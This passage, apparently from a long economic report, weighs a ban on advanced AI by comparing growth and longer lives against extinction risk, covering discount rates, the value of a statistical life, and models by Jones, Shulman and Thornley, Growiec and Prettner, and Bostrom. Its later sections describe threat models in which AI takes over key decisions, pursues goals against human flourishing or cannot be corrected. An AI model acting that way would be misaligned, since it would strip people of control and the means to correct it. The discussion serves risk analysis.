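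Turning yields into a probability is much less reliable, because the result depends on what the safe rate would be without a boom, and nobody knows that to within half a point. Suppose consumption per person will grow for the next 30 years by either 1.5% a year or, in a boom, 5.8%. With the review's parameters, the safe rate is 1.875% without the boom and 7.25% with it. If investors gave the boom a 40% chance, the 30-year yield would be about 3.2%. The actual yield of 2.2% implies a 12% chance. But if the safe rate without a boom is 1.5%, the same yield implies a 23% chance, and if it is 2%, only 7%.

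An analyst also couldn't tell from high interest rates whether to support a ban. At a μ of 1.25, a rise of two percentage points could mean that investors expect growth to be 1.6 points faster, which would raise the cost of a ban, or that they see an extra 2% chance of extinction every year, which would raise its benefit. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors would lower rates, so rates could stay the same if investors expected faster growth but also feared such a disaster.

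In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how US bond yields moved around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. This is surprising because the releases generally showed AI improving. However, there were few releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

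Interest rates also depend on who expects to gain. If most of the income from AI goes to the owners of capital, workers who fear for their wages may save more, which would hold rates down even as the economy boomed. Investors could also be wrong about AI, and bond prices would then reflect their error.

More recently, US rates have been rising. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a panel of market participants, writes in its latest *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* that investors have come to expect higher interest rates since early August. The committee points to a stronger economy and the borrowing that goes with it, continuing disruption to energy supplies and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. AI may be part of the explanation, because building data centres requires borrowing. But companies can borrow heavily for AI without anyone expecting explosive growth or extinction,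 and energy disruption would raise rates even without AI.

Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury review its discount rate before the five years are up if growth forecasts change substantially, and suggest watching for a gap between the official rate and real bond yields. Their plausible range for British growth is 1% to 1.75% a year. Even the 3.5% growth that surveyed economists expect for the United States under rapid AI progress is double the top of that range. An analyst who used that figure for Britain would need a different discount rate well before bond yields prompted the Treasury to act.

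## Putting a money value on a chance of extinction

An analyst who counts saved lives as a benefit of a ban needs a money value for them to compare them with lost income. Governments already use one when they regulate car safety and air pollution. They derived it from small risks to individuals, and there is dispute over whether it still works when the risk is that everyone dies.

### What a prevented death counts for

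The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money value governments use for preventing one expected death. In an example from the EPA, the US environmental regulator, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would pay to escape certain death.

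The US health department's central value of a statistical life for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated this March) gives $14.2 million.

Britain's equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality, is a little over £2 million. British officials also value a quality-adjusted life year at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) confirmed in *Cost Benefit Analysis*. At that rate, 34 years of good health would be worth about £2.4 million. But NICE, the government body that decides which treatments the health service should fund, was using only £20,000 to £30,000 for the same measure, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How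 should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025).

Relative to average income, the American value of a statistical life (VSL) is about three times the British one. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that American agencies mostly infer the value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. A ban could therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the United States and fail one in Britain, even if both governments agreed about the risk and the share of income they would lose.

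American practice is also unsettled. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew a consumer safety agency's 2024 guidance that had doubled the VSL for children. Children are more than a fifth of the population, so doubling their VSL would raise the value of preventing extinction by about the same proportion. The EPA has also stopped putting money values on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises that decision as a break with decades of expert advice.

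### From one person's risk to everyone's

If a ban lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it prevents 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States. Preventing them is worth $48 trillion at $14.1 million each, or about one and a half years of American output. In Britain, it would prevent 0.7 million expected deaths, which is worth about £1.5 trillion, or roughly half a year of output.

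British officials could entirely miss the ban's benefit in reducing the risk of extinction. UK government guidance defines a central estimate as the most likely value, and if the risk of extinction is 5%, the most likely number of deaths is zero. The benefit appears only if the analyst uses the expected value instead. The guidance does tell officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes, and warns that the usual ranges often omit them.

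The $48 trillion comes from simple multiplication, which fails for large risks because people can't pay more than they have. The next table shows how much of their consumption people would give up to remove a risk. It assumes that a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, roughly the American ratio, and that μ is 2, and it ignores discounting.

| Risk of death removed | VSL multiplied by the risk, as a share of one year's consumption | Most they would pay out of one year's consumption | Most they would pay each year for ten years |
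|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 64% |

Multiplying the risk of death by a fixed price per death works well for the small risks that car safety rules address. For a 10% risk, this method gives a value of 18 years of consumption, but people paying over a decade would give up at most 6.4 years' worth. An analyst assessing a ban that removes several percentage points of risk should therefore use the welfare formula, which includes a value of life, instead of a fixed price per death.

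The VSL also grows with income. The health department raises it by 1.1% a year in line with expected earnings, to $15.6 million by 2035. That rate is the right one even if an analyst expects an AI boom without the ban, because the people whom the ban saves would have the incomes possible under it.

A harder problem is whether everyone dying is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies treat it that way, and tests this with asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that US spending on it has halved the risk of a devastating impact, saving about 4,000 expected American lives over ten years for $3 billion. That implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the benchmark she uses.

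Her estimate is probably too low, because it treats an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed the whole US population. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official VSL. People may care less about extinction than the sum suggests, or they may be bad at thinking about tiny probabilities. Low spending does not show that the public is indifferent, since 60% of American adults in a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority.

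People may also care how deaths are grouped. Suppose two neighbours each have a 50% chance of dying. Under one policy exactly one of them dies, and under another a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. Under the VSL, the two policies are equally bad, since each neighbour's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same. Someone strongly averse to catastrophe would choose the first policy because it rules out both dying, while someone who wants people to share the same fate would choose the second. An analyst who adds a catastrophe premium to the VSL is adopting the first person's preference.

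Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. The VSL leaves them out because it reflects what living people pay to protect themselves. In one survey described by Shulman and Thornley, only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. These answers depend too much on how the question is framed to give analysts a stable public valuation of future people.

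### Shulman and Thornley's argument from present people

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can justify spending much more against catastrophe without counting future people at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and their argument for the United States has four premises:

1. **The risk is substantial.** They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American's own chance of dying this way in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
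2. **Governments can reduce it at moderate cost.** Measures such as better vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. **The VSL applies to these deaths.** A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 expected American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range in 2021, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
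4. **Later benefits count for less.** If the government pays everything now, the lives are saved only after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by more than half even though nearly every number is chosen to be unfavourable. About $517 billion of the $646 billion in benefits goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits rise to about 20 times the costs with a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

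The second premise is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They admit they lack the space to defend this claim fully. With their other cautious numbers, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so their conclusion would survive if the true cut were a third smaller than they claim, but not if it were ten times smaller. They have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures. Events as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect those measures to cost.

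The first premise has a problem specific to AI. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could include AI taking permanent control while leaving most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Losing control of the future might be terrible, but the VSL can't be used to value it because it covers only the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley's AI estimates also date from 2020 to 2022.

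The argument gives only limited support to a ban. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, and most of the rest goes to work on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and cures for disease. They also say it could be extremely expensive to pay researchers to stop work that carries even a very small risk. A ban would have to pass a cost-benefit test that counts its own costs.

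Shulman and Thornley include future people by asking what today's citizens would willingly pay on their behalf. If Americans would give $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley prefer this to counting every possible future life, because that would justify extreme sacrifices now for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would reject it.

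A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would fail their cautious test if the United States paid for it alone, but could pass if several countries shared the bill. Chevalier, however, expects countries that benefit from American restraint to be tempted to spend nothing. Poorer countries might even push ahead with AI because they need the income more.

### Jones's model of spending on safety

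In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend, rather than whether a given programme is worth its price. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

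In his model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption and spending *x* on safety. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

*V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts it and δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction. Safety spending lowers that chance, but only some of the risk is avoidable:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{Tx}$$

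Jones sets the risk without any spending, δ₀, at 1% and the avoidable share of that risk, φ, at a half. The number of years until the danger arrives, *T*, is ten. A full year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the avoidable risk, also set at a half, which would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. With *y* set to 1, *Tx* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Jones sets μ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

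| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP to spend each year, as Jones reports it |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

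The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is lower when spending is very effective, because less money is needed, and when it is very ineffective, because the money achieves little. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1%, but in a third it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

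These shares look far too high given Jones's own value of life. With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year blocks but values a life at 180 single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount would also be zero in far more of the simulations. A 10% risk would restore the 15.8% share, and a 5% risk would justify a share of about 8%. Large spending can still be right, but only if the risk is much higher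 than the baseline's 1% or there are much more effective ways to spend.

In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a smaller, more defensible claim that it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, to reduce extinction risk. Over ten years, that spending would total $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the benefits would cover the cost if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

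The model does not establish whether money could achieve even that, which is an empirical question. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, worries that $100 billion a year might do net harm, because people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's equation, however, spending can never raise the risk. Jones mentions slowing AI down as one possible strategy, in which case *x* would be forgone income instead of a safety budget.

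### When the expected loss has no limit

Both analyses assume that the worst outcome has a known probability and a finite cost. The economist Martin Weitzman dropped these assumptions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and found that the expected loss can then be infinite, even when disaster is very unlikely. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

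Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, on which extreme cases are vanishingly rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Someone estimating the width from a few observations has to allow for the chance that it is much wider than those observations suggest. Averaging over the possible widths produces a distribution with fat tails, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data would thin the tails, but no finite amount would make them as thin as those of a bell curve.

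When μ is above 1, the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If this loss grows at least as fast as its probability falls, including ever more extreme cases increases the expected loss without limit.

In the next table, consumption has a 1% chance of falling tenfold, a 0.1% chance of falling a hundredfold and so on, and the same chances of rising by those factors. The table uses μ = 2 and lists each outcome's contribution to the expected total, in years of today's consumption.

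| Chance | Factor | Welfare lost if consumption falls | Money gained if it rises | Welfare gained if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.00099 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Total, with all further steps | | No limit | No limit | 0.01 |

Each further step down adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman's own version concerns the value of setting aside one guaranteed unit of consumption for the future. The tails in his version are even fatter, so that value has no limit for any μ above zero.

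Cost-benefit analysis cannot determine whether a ban is worthwhile if the expected losses with and without it are both infinite. If the possible losses from advanced AI have fat enough tails, any ban that slightly reduced the danger would seem worth any price. But advanced AI might also help to prevent a pandemic or a war, and if the losses from those have fat enough tails too, banning it carries an infinite expected loss.

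William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tails of the probability distribution are fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption nears zero. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that societies would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, and they don't. Chevalier's asteroid figures are consistent with that objection. He also pointed out that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens, which removes part of the tail. Learning helps less with AI if a dangerous system could act before anyone noticed.

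If death is the worst thing that can happen to people, and each life has a finite value, the expected loss is finite. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption and has 40 years remaining, each of those years is worth 4.5 times annual consumption. Capping every loss in the table at 4.5 reduces the total expected loss from infinity to 0.05.

The same calculation shows that the utility formula gives implausible results at low incomes. At a μ of 2, cutting consumption to 18% of its present level, about $10,000 a year for an average American, produces a loss of 4.5. Below that level, the formula implies that life is worse than death, yet billions of people live on less and value their lives. This strengthens Nordhaus's case against trusting the formula when consumption is near zero.

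Weitzman knew that a limit of this kind would make the answer finite, and he built one into the theorem, but he worried that the result would depend heavily on where the analyst set it. For Americans alive today, the limit is 340 million lives at $14.1 million each, or about $4,800 trillion. Counting future generations could make it far larger. Once the limit is set, the expected loss from extinction is proportional to its probability, so the dispute is about how likely extinction is rather than how large the loss would be.

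### The upper tail of growth

If a small chance of disaster can dominate an assessment, perhaps a small chance of enormous wealth should too. It can when gains are counted in money, because the expected money gain in the table grows without limit in the same way as the expected welfare loss. An analyst who used that gain would find the cost of a ban infinite.

Converting the gains to welfare removes the problem, because when μ is 2, even unlimited riches are worth at most one extra year of today's consumption for each year enjoyed. The first step, a 1% chance of a tenfold rise, supplies nearly nine-tenths of the total, and making the tail fatter would hardly change it. As long as extra income loses value fast enough, this limits an optimist's appeal to extreme gains but not a pessimist's appeal to extreme losses.

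How quickly the probabilities of extreme outcomes must fall to keep the expected value finite depends on μ. When μ is above 1, the value of gains has a ceiling but the value of losses has no limit. Below 1, even falling to zero consumption is a finite loss, while gains are unlimited. At exactly 1, neither has a limit, and a sufficiently fat upper tail could make the expected gain infinite. But growth would have to be extraordinary for this to matter much. At a μ of 1, a one-in-a-million chance of a millionfold rise in consumption adds only 0.00001 years of consumption to the expected gain, compared with one year when the gain is counted in money.

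This asymmetry applies to consumption. If superintelligence let people live far longer, the extra years would not lose value in the same way, and the upper tail would matter more. Capping losses at the value of life also weakens the asymmetry, because both tails are then finite and the comparison again depends on ordinary probabilities.

### How likely is extinction?

No frequency data exist for human extinction, so every estimate is a judgement. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk before 2070 at roughly 5% in 2021 and raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022. Breaking a forecast into steps makes it easier to criticise, but the probability assigned to each step is still a judgement.

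More than 2,500 AI researchers answered the largest survey that Jones cites, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Their median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and their averages were above 10%. Like Ord's estimate, some of these cover permanent loss of control as well as death. Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

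In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys with a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad only around 2030 or later, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This doesn't show that their estimates of the danger were too low, only that they underestimated how fast AI would improve.

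More recent figures come mostly from individuals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Kokotajlo's 15% chance of total catastrophe assumes that governments adopt Plan A. Chevalier notes that some experts' estimates are as low as the risk from asteroids. The chance of an asteroid impact that could cause civilisation to collapse is about 1 in 700,000 a year.

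| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe loss of control | Depends on the question | 5% or 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Total catastrophe, with Plan A | Not specified | 15% |
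| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified | 25% |

The highest figure is 66 times the lowest, partly because the figures cover different events and periods. The amount people would pay varies less. If the whole risk fell within the next few decades, then under the earlier calculation they would give up at most about 6% of their consumption each year for ten years to remove a 0.38% risk completely, and about 82% to remove a 25% risk. A ban might remove only a fraction of the risk.

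When an analyst averages the estimates, the higher ones usually dominate. Suppose the analyst gives 90% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and 10% to Ord's figure. The average is 1.3%, and three-quarters of it comes from Ord's figure.

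## Models that weigh growth and longer lives against extinction

Whether a 1.3% chance of extinction is too high depends on what people would gain by accepting it. Several researchers have weighed the gains from AI against the risk of extinction in one equation to find the highest risk worth taking. Their answers range from about one in 100,000 to 97%. Disagreement about AI explains very little of that range.

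### The highest risk worth taking

The best-known model comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024. Society makes a single choice. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is first a one-off chance, *p*, that everyone dies. If people survive, their total welfare on either path is:

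$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-(\delta+m)t}\,u(c_t)\,dt, \qquad u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\mu}}{1-\mu}$$

Here *m* is the yearly death rate and δ is the rate of pure time preference, set at 1%. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000.

AI is worth having if (1 − *p*) times welfare with it exceeds welfare without it, so the highest acceptable risk is:

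$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{no AI}}}{W_{\text{AI}}}$$

At a μ of 2, with today's consumption set to 1, *ū* is 7 and the sums are short:

$$W_{\text{no AI}} = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.04} = 325, \qquad W_{\text{AI}} = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.12} = 341.7$$

The first term in each is the welfare people would have if they were infinitely rich from the start. The second term is how far they fall short of that while they are still getting richer. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

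| μ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.25 | 17.3% | 32.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The row for μ = 1.25 uses the same formula with the value that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain. The other rows are Jones's own results.

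When μ is close to 1, growth of 10% a year keeps adding welfare, because consumption doubles about every seven years. At exactly 1, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing. At a μ of 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of welfare, and infinite riches could raise that only to 7. A person should therefore refuse a gamble between infinite riches and death if the chance of death is above one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

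People on different incomes would set different limits on the risk they would accept. At a μ of 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a 10% risk in return for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average would accept a risk of only 2.4%. The richer person has less to gain from growth and puts a higher monetary value on their life.

These limits compare AI with no AI. If a partial ban permitted AI that raised growth to 4%, the acceptable risk at a μ of 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%.

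Jones also considers a danger that recurs every year for as long as people run the AI. With a μ of 1 and a 1% yearly risk, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a 2% yearly risk, they should never switch it on, because a year of AI adds 10% to consumption, but a 2% chance of losing a life worth six times consumption is as bad as losing 12%. No forecaster can reliably tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so at a μ of 1 this version gives a government very little guidance. The result is less extreme with a μ of 2, since people should stop after four and a half years even at the lower risk.

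### Longer lives as a forgone gain

AI that cut death rates would change these results more than any amount of extra wealth. At a μ of 2, unlimited consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Halving the death rate with no extra growth would make a 26% risk acceptable.

The formula caps how good any one year can be, but not how many years people live. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units" because a person can weigh a smaller chance of dying from cancer directly against a larger chance of dying in a catastrophe.

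Halving the death rate is a very large change. In the model, it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 as soon as people adopt the AI. But even if AI cut the death rate by a tenth, the acceptable risk at a μ of 2 would double, from 4.9% to 9.7%. An assessment that measured the gains forgone under a ban only by income could therefore miss the largest of them.

### Dangers that come later

In the one-off version of that model, people who survive the arrival of AI are safe from it afterwards. Growiec and Prettner allow for dangers that emerge later. Their forecast has four steps: transformative AI arrives (*p₁*), it takes over the most important decisions (*p₂*), and either its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p₃*) or they begin well but nobody can correct them when they go wrong (*p₄*). The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control, is:

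$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

With invented probabilities of 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%, it comes to 8% from the first route and 3.2% from the second.

The second route covers several kinds of failure. An AI might pursue a definition of welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, and do no harm until it finds a way to produce everything else without fresh water. Pollution or other side effects might build up as the economy grows. People might also come to depend on an AI that then stops working.

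In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decision-making otherwise holds the economy back. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. To compare the two paths, they discount each year's welfare, multiply it by the chance that humanity is still alive, and add up the results. With 30% growth after a takeover and 3% time preference, they find that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% at a μ of 1. At a μ of 2, which they consider realistic, the limit is about one in 100,000. They conclude that a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless it was almost completely safe.

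The second limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's because of the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner describe consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, but their published results match a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. They appear to have used an annual income in dollars instead of a ratio. At a μ of 2, people with that much consumption already have 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption instead, the same growth and discounting give an acceptable risk of about 8%. The result for a μ of 1 is more credible, because the same starting level then makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption.

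With μ set to 1, Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even after that cut, consumption growing at 30% a year would return to its starting level within seven years. They contrast this willingness to pay with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and call the underinvestment colossal. But 87.5% is the most people would pay for complete safety. The model has no equation for how much safety a given sum can buy, so it cannot show how much a government should spend.

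### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped establish the view that preventing extinction should be a global priority, largely because so many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets those future people aside and asks what would be best for people already alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective.

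He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without surgery but might die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Under a permanent ban, people would continue to die at the usual ages.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once then lengthens the average life if:

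$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 97.1\%$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A government could also delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Someone with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year of waiting, so a further year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by enough to make up for that. Bostrom's assumptions lead to a simple stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

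$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the death rates before and after the launch, and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

The next table keeps the same rate of safety progress. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

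| What the model includes | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| A 3% discount rate | Launch at once | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | Launch at once | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years |

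If safety never improves, waiting has no benefit, so the choice is again between now and never. Discounting at 3% then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Finite delays are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. With discounting alone, an 80% risk that shrinks by 1% a year justifies waiting 76 years.

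In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have a working system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before releasing it.

The 40-year average hides a conflict between generations. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under the stopping rule someone with ten years left to live should want to launch within four months, while someone with 80 years left should want to wait 15 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should accept a shorter delay.

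Medical progress under a ban would reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than ten years does today. He tests how such a change would affect the timing but doesn't estimate its probability. An analyst assessing a ban would need that estimate, because the AI still allowed under the ban may do much of this medical research.

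### Objections to leaving out future people

Häggström is a mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI. He cares about future generations, and his main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's equations leave them out. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the half of the argument that favours speed and leaving the other half for later.

A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to the past. Every earlier generation also faced certain death. If each had cared only about its own members, it should have risked everything for any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

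Bostrom replied there that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He also argued that governments act more like guardians of their current citizens than neutral guardians of everyone who might live. His critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

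The critic's distinction greatly changes the model's results. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Even a modest concern for future people therefore overturns the advice to hurry, at least when safety improves at a reasonable pace. The same participant found an error in the paper. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years, not the printed 14.

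Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects most would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

One commenter pointed out that the 97% limit would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model only calculates when a risk raises average life expectancy, and that such a rise doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

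In the model, everyone also gets the longer life. If only one person in 100 received the treatments, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the limit would fall from 97% to 25%. Other participants worried about outcomes worse than death, which the model leaves out, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently.

### One case through both models

Jones's model puts the highest acceptable extinction risk at 4.9% when μ is 2 and growth is 10%, while Bostrom's simplest model puts it at 97.1%. The next table starts from Jones's result and changes one assumption at a time until it reaches Bostrom's.

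| Change made, keeping all earlier changes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's case, with a death rate of 1% on both paths | 4.9% |
| AI halves the death rate to 0.5% | 29% |
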